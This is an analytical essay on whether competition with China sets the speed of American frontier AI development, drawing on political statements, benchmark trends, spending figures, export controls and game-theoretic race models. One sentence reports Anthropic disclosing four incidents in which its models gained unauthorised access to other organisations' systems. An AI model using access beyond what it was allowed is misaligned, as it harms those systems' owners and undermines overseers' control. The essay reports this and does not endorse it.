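Anthropic argues that it matters militarily who gets a new capability first. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built the model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the weaknesses. In that case, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, even if the other side caught up later.

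The company also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common method of evading safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but American models have safety problems too. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Chen (2026) pointed this out in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the state-run Global Times.

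*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the strongest version of the fear, which it calls the dominance doctrine. One country takes the lead in AI, and recursive self-improvement keeps widening that lead. The leader then uses its models to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or defences that stop its nuclear missiles. Eventually it can disarm its rivals and shut down their AI programmes with little loss to itself. This assumes that the leader can control the system it has built. If nobody can, everyone loses, including the leader.

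The doctrine gives both companies and countries a reason to hurry. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. If that prediction is right, Anthropic would need to hurry even if OpenAI were its only competitor.

A sincere fear of China doesn't necessarily speed up American AI development. Anthropic's main recommendations in its 2028 paper are to close gaps in the chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI. The first two would do more to slow Chinese developers than to speed up American ones, and could in principle give American companies more time for safety work. Whether the companies would use the time that way depends largely on their competition with each other.

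### The American statements of September 2026

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he warned that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggested that he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace on 12 September, the administration answered him with the argument Bessent had already been making.

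Trump replied the next day, during a trip to Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but did not describe any, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, and later called the companies' concerns a hoax. A president who believes the dangers are imaginary has little reason to slow down even without a rival, so Trump's answer is not enough to tell how much China affects his decision.

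House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on the same day that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later, Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would lose its edge. But he added that AI companies could regulate themselves and that "if they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

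Those positions are hard to reconcile. If a slower pace would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the leading companies chose it. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, similarly supported any company that slowed down because its own models frightened it, but told the companies to stop pretending they needed permission. Both men seem to object at least as much to government control as to lost speed. Sacks also accused the companies of wanting a slowdown for selfish reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He suspected they wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors, and noted that they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. His suspicion is as reasonable as the AI Now Institute's suspicion of Facebook, and has the same limits.

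Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the administration was looking for "the optimal growth rate", balancing innovation and safety. The phrase, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, implies that AI could grow too fast. At the same hearing, he used competition with China to argue for keeping advanced chips from other countries and for releasing more open American models. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reported that he presented open models as a way to counter Chinese ones. Open American models might extend the American lead by winning back customers who now choose cheap Chinese models, but they could also reduce it, because Chinese developers could download them and learn from them.

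### What Chinese leaders and companies aim for

Chinese leaders also describe AI in competitive terms. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China had to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology, urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, described AI in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, as a commanding height in the competition between major powers. Abiri collects these statements and finds signs that they affected regulation. When China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it kept strict controls on content but dropped a draft requirement that every service obtain a licence in advance.

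The evidence from China is thinner than the evidence from the United States because China has no open hearings or lobbying records to compare with the public statements. As Abiri notes, researchers have to infer Beijing's intentions from speeches and successive versions of rules. A Chinese official who privately doubted the official line would rarely leave a public record of those doubts.

Later plans focus more on using AI than on building the most capable model. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It aims to introduce AI across industry, partly to support economic growth and deal with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning body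 compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people.

Spending and organisation are better evidence of a race than what leaders and companies say. A national project to build AGI as quickly as possible would probably gather China's scarce chips in a few places, but Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to do this. That finding is informative but not conclusive, since companies can train powerful models without such an effort and the government could begin one later.

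Some Chinese companies have stated larger ambitions than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. But their resources are much smaller than those of American companies. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks general intelligence requires a body that can act in the physical world.

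Analysts explain the difference between the American and Chinese strategies in two ways. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sees Beijing's approach as a long-standing preference, in which the party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, emphasises that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. If Sheehan is right, China might continue on its present course even with unlimited chips, whereas Ng's explanation suggests that Chinese companies might behave much more like American ones as soon as they had enough chips and capital. Both explanations could be true, and recent Chinese plans don't show how much each accounts for, because the shortage has affected all of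 them.

The Foreign Ministry's statements of September 2026 are also inconclusive. On 9 September, spokeswoman Mao Ning answered American accusations of distillation by crediting China's progress to its own technological strength, Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc* reported. Five days later, her colleague Guo Jiakun responded to the American debate about slowing down without saying whether China would do so. He called for the open and inclusive development of AI and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only obstruct its governance.

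Beijing had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had combined his proposal with a call for tighter chip controls against China. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst whom Qi quoted in the Global Times, thought that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to do it. He also insisted to Chen that the United States could not constrain China's progress. A state-run newspaper chose these comments to support an official position. They suggest that China's government would reject a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead, but they provide little evidence of how it would respond to equal limits on both countries.

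### How far the race is an American story

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it misrepresents Chinese policy and could become true because people act on it. An investigation by the newsletter Transformer reaches much the same conclusion, but not independently, because its author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer discloses that its main funder has also supported some of the organisations that, by the newsletter's account, shaped Biden's policy.

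Chinese policy supports part of his view. The public record shows a government that wants AI in factories, offices and the army and keeps general AI as a distant option, although American politicians often describe it as racing to AGI. American statements can also harden Chinese attitudes. When the White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that it made life very hard for people in China who argued for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it shows how talk of a race in one country could weaken opponents of racing in the other.

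The word "fiction" goes too far, however, if it suggests that American companies have no Chinese competitors with the same goal. Alibaba and DeepSeek want to build general AI, even if the five-year plan is vague about it, and Beijing can take control of what they build. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. His disagreement with supporters of the dominance doctrine is therefore partly about timing. He objects to treating that possibility as a fact about Chinese policy today, while they think it would be too late to act once there was proof.

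The evidence better supports the view that some Chinese companies are competing to build general AI with limited resources, under a government that values them mainly for other reasons. This could still worry American leaders, but it is weak evidence that China would rush ahead regardless of the consequences if American companies slowed down.

### What the public thinks

Polls might show whether American politicians could accept a slower pace without losing votes. In an NBC News poll, 70% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026). But the question did not mention China, and people who worry about AI can worry even more about a Chinese lead. A more useful poll would ask whether people would support slower American development if China did not slow down, and again if China agreed to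 the same limits. The difference between the two answers would show how much public support for slowing down depends on China doing the same.

The dispute over data centres gives rough, indirect evidence of how voters weigh competition with China against other concerns. In late August 2026 Trump warned that local opposition to data centres could give China an advantage, yet politicians in both parties were avoiding the projects and many communities were still trying to block them. For these voters, competition with China evidently did not outweigh the loss of farmland and water or higher electricity bills. But they were rejecting a building near their homes, and the harm from that is more immediate than the benefit of a slower national pace of AI development would be.

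## Before-and-after comparisons: whether rivalry with China changed the speed

If competition with China sets the speed of American AI development, the speed should change when the competition does. Three events can test this: the chip controls of October 2022, the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and a run of strong Chinese models in the summer of 2026. The best American models did not clearly start improving faster after any of them, and the largest American technology companies did not visibly change their spending plans in response. The acceleration with the clearest start date probably began in 2024, before R1, as American labs adopted a new training method.

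### How fast capability and spending have grown

Epoch AI looked for a change of speed in its index by fitting two straight lines that meet at a single date. In the best fit, that date is 8 April 2024, and the top score rose by about 8 points a year before it and by more than 15 afterwards. The date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, because only 17 of the 149 models set a new top score. When Epoch repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, two lines did better than one in 80–90% of them, depending on the criterion. A later Epoch analysis found a steady rise of 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026.

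The most likely cause of the acceleration is technical. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of performance and found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and giving models more compute to answer each question, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each change. Progress accelerated on three of the four measures, and all three were weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Part of the acceleration may therefore be specific to the skills that labs chose to train.

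Spending has grown quickly too. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build most of the large American data centres, and figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply that they invested about $250 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, put the total at $410 billion in 2025 and the companies' plans for 2026 at $725 billion. Spending therefore rose by about two-thirds in 2025, with a planned rise of more than three-quarters in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. These sums also pay for ordinary cloud services and for running existing models, so they are only a rough guide to spending on frontier AI.

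### After the chip controls

The October 2022 controls came before Epoch's entire interval for the date of the acceleration. One straight line fits the index from the end of 2021 to April 2024, although there are few models from before 2023 and their scores are uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-4 five months after the controls, too soon for it to have been a response to them. GPT-4 held the record for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024 by less than half a point, while GPT-4 had raised the record by about seven. If the controls, or the fear of China behind them, had sped up development in the United States, there should have been some sign of it in the year after GPT-4, but the record barely moved.

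Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, within Epoch's interval. Chips that Chinese companies could no longer buy may have gone to American labs. But a lab needs many months to install new chips and train a model on them, so any such chips could hardly have changed the speed by April 2024.

### After DeepSeek R1

R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, three points below the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. DeepSeek appeared to have built R1 cheaply, and investors worried that AI might not need so many of Nvidia's chips. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as a result. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward.

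American capability did not jump after R1. OpenAI's o1 kept the record until the end of March, the longest lead since GPT-4's. In the year between the releases of o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025, the record rose by 12.4 points, slightly less than the trend. This is a weak test, because OpenAI had set only two records with reasoning models before R1, too few to estimate the earlier speed reliably. Still, it makes a dramatic response unlikely.

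R1 may have changed release dates more than capability. Google released a reasoning model the day after R1, and OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after it. Neither company could have developed a model in that time, but either could have released a nearly finished one early. That would have given customers the models a little sooner without speeding up the underlying research. Altman's promise was also about releases.

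Spending did not clearly respond to R1 either. In early January, before R1 came out, Microsoft had already announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI data centres. The four companies' investment grew considerably in 2025 but accelerated only in 2026. R1 was also an ambiguous signal for anyone deciding how much to spend, since a cheap and capable model could be a reason to buy fewer chips.

The American government's response was mixed. Advocates of light regulation often cited R1, and in July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan and ordered faster permits for data centres. By the end of the year, however, President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a better chip than Chinese companies could previously buy legally. A government concerned only with keeping its lead in capability would probably not have allowed those sales.

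### After the Chinese releases of summer 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 157.3 on the index in July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro followed within a month, at 156.4 and 155.2. All three were closer to the frontier than most earlier Chinese models had been, but still at least five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had held the record since June. By 1 September no American company had released a model that beat Fable 5, and the record was almost three points below Epoch's trend line.

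Investment plans changed little. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 rose from over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, and was $720–740 billion in October. By then, Meta had raised its minimum by $5 billion, and Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work for safety reasons.

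The record then rose sharply. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to the website Globaia. Epoch's trend implied a score of about 168, with a 90% range up to roughly 174. This score and the trend may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch recalculates all scores as it adds models. Still, based on timing alone, this jump is the best candidate for an American response to Chinese progress.

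Anthropic's known training schedule makes that explanation less likely. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws on internal company data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three recent unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic must have started the first before it saw Kimi K3. METR also dates the company's faster progress from October 2025, when the best Chinese model was about five points below the record. No Chinese release that autumn caused nearly as much alarm as R1 had.

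### The missing control group

These comparisons have no control group, because nobody can observe an American industry with the same engineers, chips and investors but no Chinese competitor. Several things also changed at once. For example, R1 came out on the day Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, so if the index's growth rate had changed that spring, nobody could have told which event caused it.

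A before-and-after comparison can detect the effect of a change in rivalry, but not the effect of constant pressure. American companies and officials have warned about China since 2017. If that fear has added three points to the index every year since, the trend would look as straight as it does now. Spending also reacts slowly. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and a new Chinese model would not quickly change those commitments.

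Small effects are also hard to detect. Epoch's 90% range for a new record in mid-December 2025 was more than six points wide. An extra three points in the year after R1, a fifth of the usual yearly gain, would have been indistinguishable from chance.

The evidence is strong against the claim that Chinese breakthroughs cause American labs to speed up suddenly, but weak against the claim that rivalry adds a modest amount of speed all the time. The acceleration began before R1, so R1 cannot have started it, although it may have helped to keep the pace up. If speed had doubled after R1, the index would have gained about 14 extra points within a year. A change that large would be clearly visible unless something else slowed American labs by a similar amount at the same time.

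### Competition among American companies

American companies have had closer competitors at home than in China. By The Decoder's count, a new model took the lead on Epoch AI's index 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and typically held it for about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's table, all 17 models came from American companies, with 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, and companies often overtook their own models.

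The acceleration fits this contest rather well. For a year after GPT-4, no company matched OpenAI, and the record barely moved. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in February 2024, and OpenAI retook the lead on 9 April, one day after the best estimate for the change of speed. So close a match is a coincidence, because the interval around that estimate is 17 months wide. Still, the frontier began to move quickly at about the time when several American companies could reach it, which suggests that the contest may have sped up progress. Faster progress could also have produced the closer contest. Once the methods behind GPT-4 had spread, more companies could build models at that level, and frequent improvements gave each of them more chances to take the lead.

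The companies certainly time their releases in response to each other. OpenAI released o3 sixteen days after Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models on the same day. As with R1, a response within three weeks can only be a decision about when to launch. When a record lasts seven weeks, some American company will soon break it after almost any event, including a Chinese release. Individual examples are therefore weak evidence.

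The stronger argument that domestic competition sets the pace is that American companies earn much of their money from customers who want the best model available, and only another American company has been able to offer a better one. Chinese companies mostly compete on price, and an American lab can respond by lowering its own prices or offering a smaller model, without training a more capable one.

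Chinese companies may still put some commercial pressure on the leading American developers. When an open-weight model matches an American model released a few months earlier, customers have less reason to pay for the American one, and its maker needs something better to sell. This has little to do with national power, since a similar open model from France or California would have the same effect. The pressure should have been strongest in 2026, when American models lost their majority of the traffic on OpenRouter. American progress from December 2025 to June 2026 was about 15 points a year, close to the existing trend, so any effect was small or took longer to appear.

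There is no control group for domestic competition either, and some of the money and political support behind it may depend on fear of China. But its timing matches the acceleration, the companies are closely matched, and losing has immediate consequences. Domestic competition probably affects the speed of the American frontier more than rivalry with China does.

### Revenue and AI-assisted research

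Rapidly growing sales would encourage companies to invest even without a dangerous rival. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the average growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased.

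The companies that own the data centres give similar reasons for spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that the cloud division would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and that the company could not meet demand for its data centres. Executives talk about profits to shareholders, just as they talk about China to politicians, but the growth in sales is real and would justify much of the investment without competition from China.

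Investors can also slow the spending. After the third-quarter results of 2026, the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value within a day. Amazon, Google and Meta had spent more cash than their businesses brought in, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to raise $85 billion by issuing shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Whether it does depends largely on whether lenders and shareholders expect a return.

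Since late 2025, AI itself has probably become another cause of the acceleration. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress rose from about 15 points a year to 29. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

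These figures describe one company. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included, either because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump instead of lasting acceleration, and that METR's case depends on unreleased ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

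If METR is right, a new threat from China isn't needed to explain the latest acceleration. Better tools let a company go faster, but competition may still explain why it uses the whole gain to build stronger models instead of devoting some of it to safety. Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

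### Where the American government matters

The American government has the most influence over things that companies cannot simply buy, above all land, electricity and permission to build. In early 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of data-centre projects. Judging by Fitzgerald's figures, that is about as much as the four companies invested in that quarter. The comparison is loose because a project's cost is spread over several years, but it shows that faster permits could add a meaningful amount of compute. Microsoft's cut in October, caused by late deliveries, also suggests that construction sometimes limits growth more than willingness to spend does.

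The most plausible way for rivalry with China to speed up American AI is for politicians to cite China to justify faster permits, so that more data centres open and labs train larger models. This process is slow. Even if the July 2025 order led companies to build new data centres, these would only be starting to affect models by late 2026, so the index so far provides almost no evidence about this effect.

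Defence contracts matter much less, because the Pentagon's AI budget is tiny compared with private investment. A contract may influence which capabilities a supplier develops, but it does not fund the development of frontier AI.

The effect of light regulation is harder to judge because there were few rules to remove. Biden's order had required some developers to report on their models and safety tests but did not limit how quickly they could build them, and the index's trend did not change after Trump revoked the order. Preventing future rules may matter more, as strict testing requirements could have delayed later models. The government has also held back AI development in the name of national security, as in June 2026, when it cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

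### What export controls did to China

Chinese progress varied more than American progress. The rates below, calculated from Epoch's scores, show how fast each country's best models improved before and after the US relaxed its chip rules in late 2025.

| Period | Best American models | Best Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 to December 2025 | 13 points a year (o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro) | 8 points a year (R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2) |
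| December 2025 to summer 2026 | 15 points a year (GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5) | 17 points a year (DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K3) |

Chinese progress doubled in speed once the Commerce Department began to approve large chip exports, as one would expect if a chip shortage had held Chinese companies back. But the exports can explain only part of the speedup. Approval did not mean immediate delivery, and chips that arrived in spring would have been of limited use for a model released in July. Chinese companies were also renting computers abroad and, by American accounts, distilling American models on a huge scale. Starting the comparison from R1, an exceptional model for its time, also makes the rest of 2025 look slow and the later speedup look larger.

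Over a longer period the controls look less effective. In November 2023 the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was nine points behind GPT-4, whereas Kimi K3 was five points behind Claude Fable 5. Critics can fairly say that China reduced the gap in spite of the controls. However, DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia designed that chip to fall just under the 2022 limits, and Washington restricted it only a year later, so R1's success was a poor test of strict controls. LaC News24 points out that Chinese companies could also still use the best chips remotely.

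The effect of export controls on China is the difference between its labs' current progress and the progress they would make if they could buy chips freely. Under the Institute for Progress's rule that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, Chinese labs with twice their present compute would be about three months closer to the frontier. That is a large share of their lag of six or seven months. The delays at Tencent and Z.ai in November 2026, when chips grew scarce, also suggest that the controls slow Chinese developers when Washington closes loopholes. There is a good case that the controls have slowed China, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

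The export controls have probably encouraged China's chip industry too. Beijing wanted to make its own advanced chips long before 2022, and acknowledged in its 2017 plan that the country was behind. The controls brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. A Chinese company that cannot get enough of Nvidia's processors has to consider Huawei's, even if they are slower and the software is worse, and those sales pay for the next design. So far the result is modest. Domestic chips supply about a third of China's computing power, or roughly 3% of the world's, and Huawei still relies heavily on foreign memory.

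US export controls can slow Chinese AI development now, but each restriction also gives China another reason to become self-sufficient, which would make its AI development harder to slow later. How soon the second effect outweighs the first depends more on Chinese chip factories than on Chinese AI labs. Until those factories can make advanced chips and memory in large quantities, the US keeps considerable influence over the speed of Chinese AI development.

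## Formal models of why competitors speed up

Economists and philosophers can use mathematical models to compare a competitive AI industry with one that has no competition. In most of these models, developers want a prize that favours whoever is ahead, and they share a danger that grows as they advance. As a result, they go faster or take fewer precautions than they would under a joint plan. Results differ between models on whether extra competitors make this worse and whether developers should know more about each other. The models are built on the assumption that rivalry matters, so they can explain how it might add speed but can't measure how much it adds in the real industry.

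### Safety as the price of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

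A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, because that is the probability that its AI works. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the probability that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

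*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. A leader who tried for 0.8 at that level of enmity would lose, because the second team could win with safety of just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

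In this model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, which is one argument for trying to hold a rival back. But the formula also includes the follower's enmity. The more the follower would hate to lose, the more the leader cuts its precautions, whatever the leader thinks of the follower. A policy that widened the gap but made the follower more hostile could leave safety no higher than before.

The online essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes the race to the bottom in very simple models to unrealistic assumptions. One questionable assumption is that the competitor with the highest score always wins. Under that assumption, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, while in a real industry it would usually improve a company's chances only slightly.

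### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors model many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random from 0 up to a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The table applies their formulas to a case with enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

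| What each team knows | Probability of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams increase the danger in all three rows and, at least with two teams, so does more information. A team with no information has to consider its average chance of winning, but a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

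Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion about how the number of competitors affects danger. In his model, players compete through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. If AI development works this way, going from one lab to two matters most, and adding a Chinese competitor to several American ones need not increase the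 danger.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

A year later, Polborn co-authored a model in which more competitors do make things worse (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*). Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same fixed total, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. A Chinese industry that brought its own chips and engineers would be a different case, because it would also add to the total.

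Their most surprising result is that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 10 for each of two firms, and that otherwise the winner gains 4. The expected value of winning is then 2.8 − 3, or −0.2, so both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while its rival continues still faces the expected loss of 3 and gives up the expected gain of 2.8, so it does better by staying in.

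Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. It could account for executives who warn about AI but build it anyway, without assuming they are dishonest. Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may want industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That motive is also self-interested, but it is more respectable than the one David Sacks suspects, which is a desire to hold back newer competitors.

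The effect of chips also depends on the number of firms. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and precautions. A shortage of computing power would therefore slow an industry with few firms without necessarily making it safer.

### When competitors can stop together

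At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of why coordination is hard.

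Two firms advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the frontier further might cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the danger ends once both have stopped. When they stop depends on how much further progress would raise profits and how likely it is to cause a disaster. Suppose that another month of progress would permanently raise a firm's profits by 5% if its rival stood still, and that it carries a 2% risk of disaster. The firm should continue until the gain has fallen to 2%, because the risk then cancels it out.

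If each firm immediately sees what the other does, neither continues past this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, now alone at the frontier, will also prefer to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier ends up between the point where a monopolist would stop and the point where the two rates meet. These points are the same if a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm is, and two competitors then stop exactly where a monopolist would. Intense competition therefore need not push a dangerous technology further than a monopolist would, provided everyone can see when a rival stops.

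This result can fail if firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped. They may then race forever, making disaster certain. Faster detection guarantees that the race ends, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, so the frontier overshoots. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. If that suspicion is strong, the firms race until disaster strikes. At an intermediate level of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can do harm at the intermediate level, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster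 still.

In that model, a firm can choose only when to stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also lets firms choose their speed, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the most advanced firm's progress does not exceed safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β.

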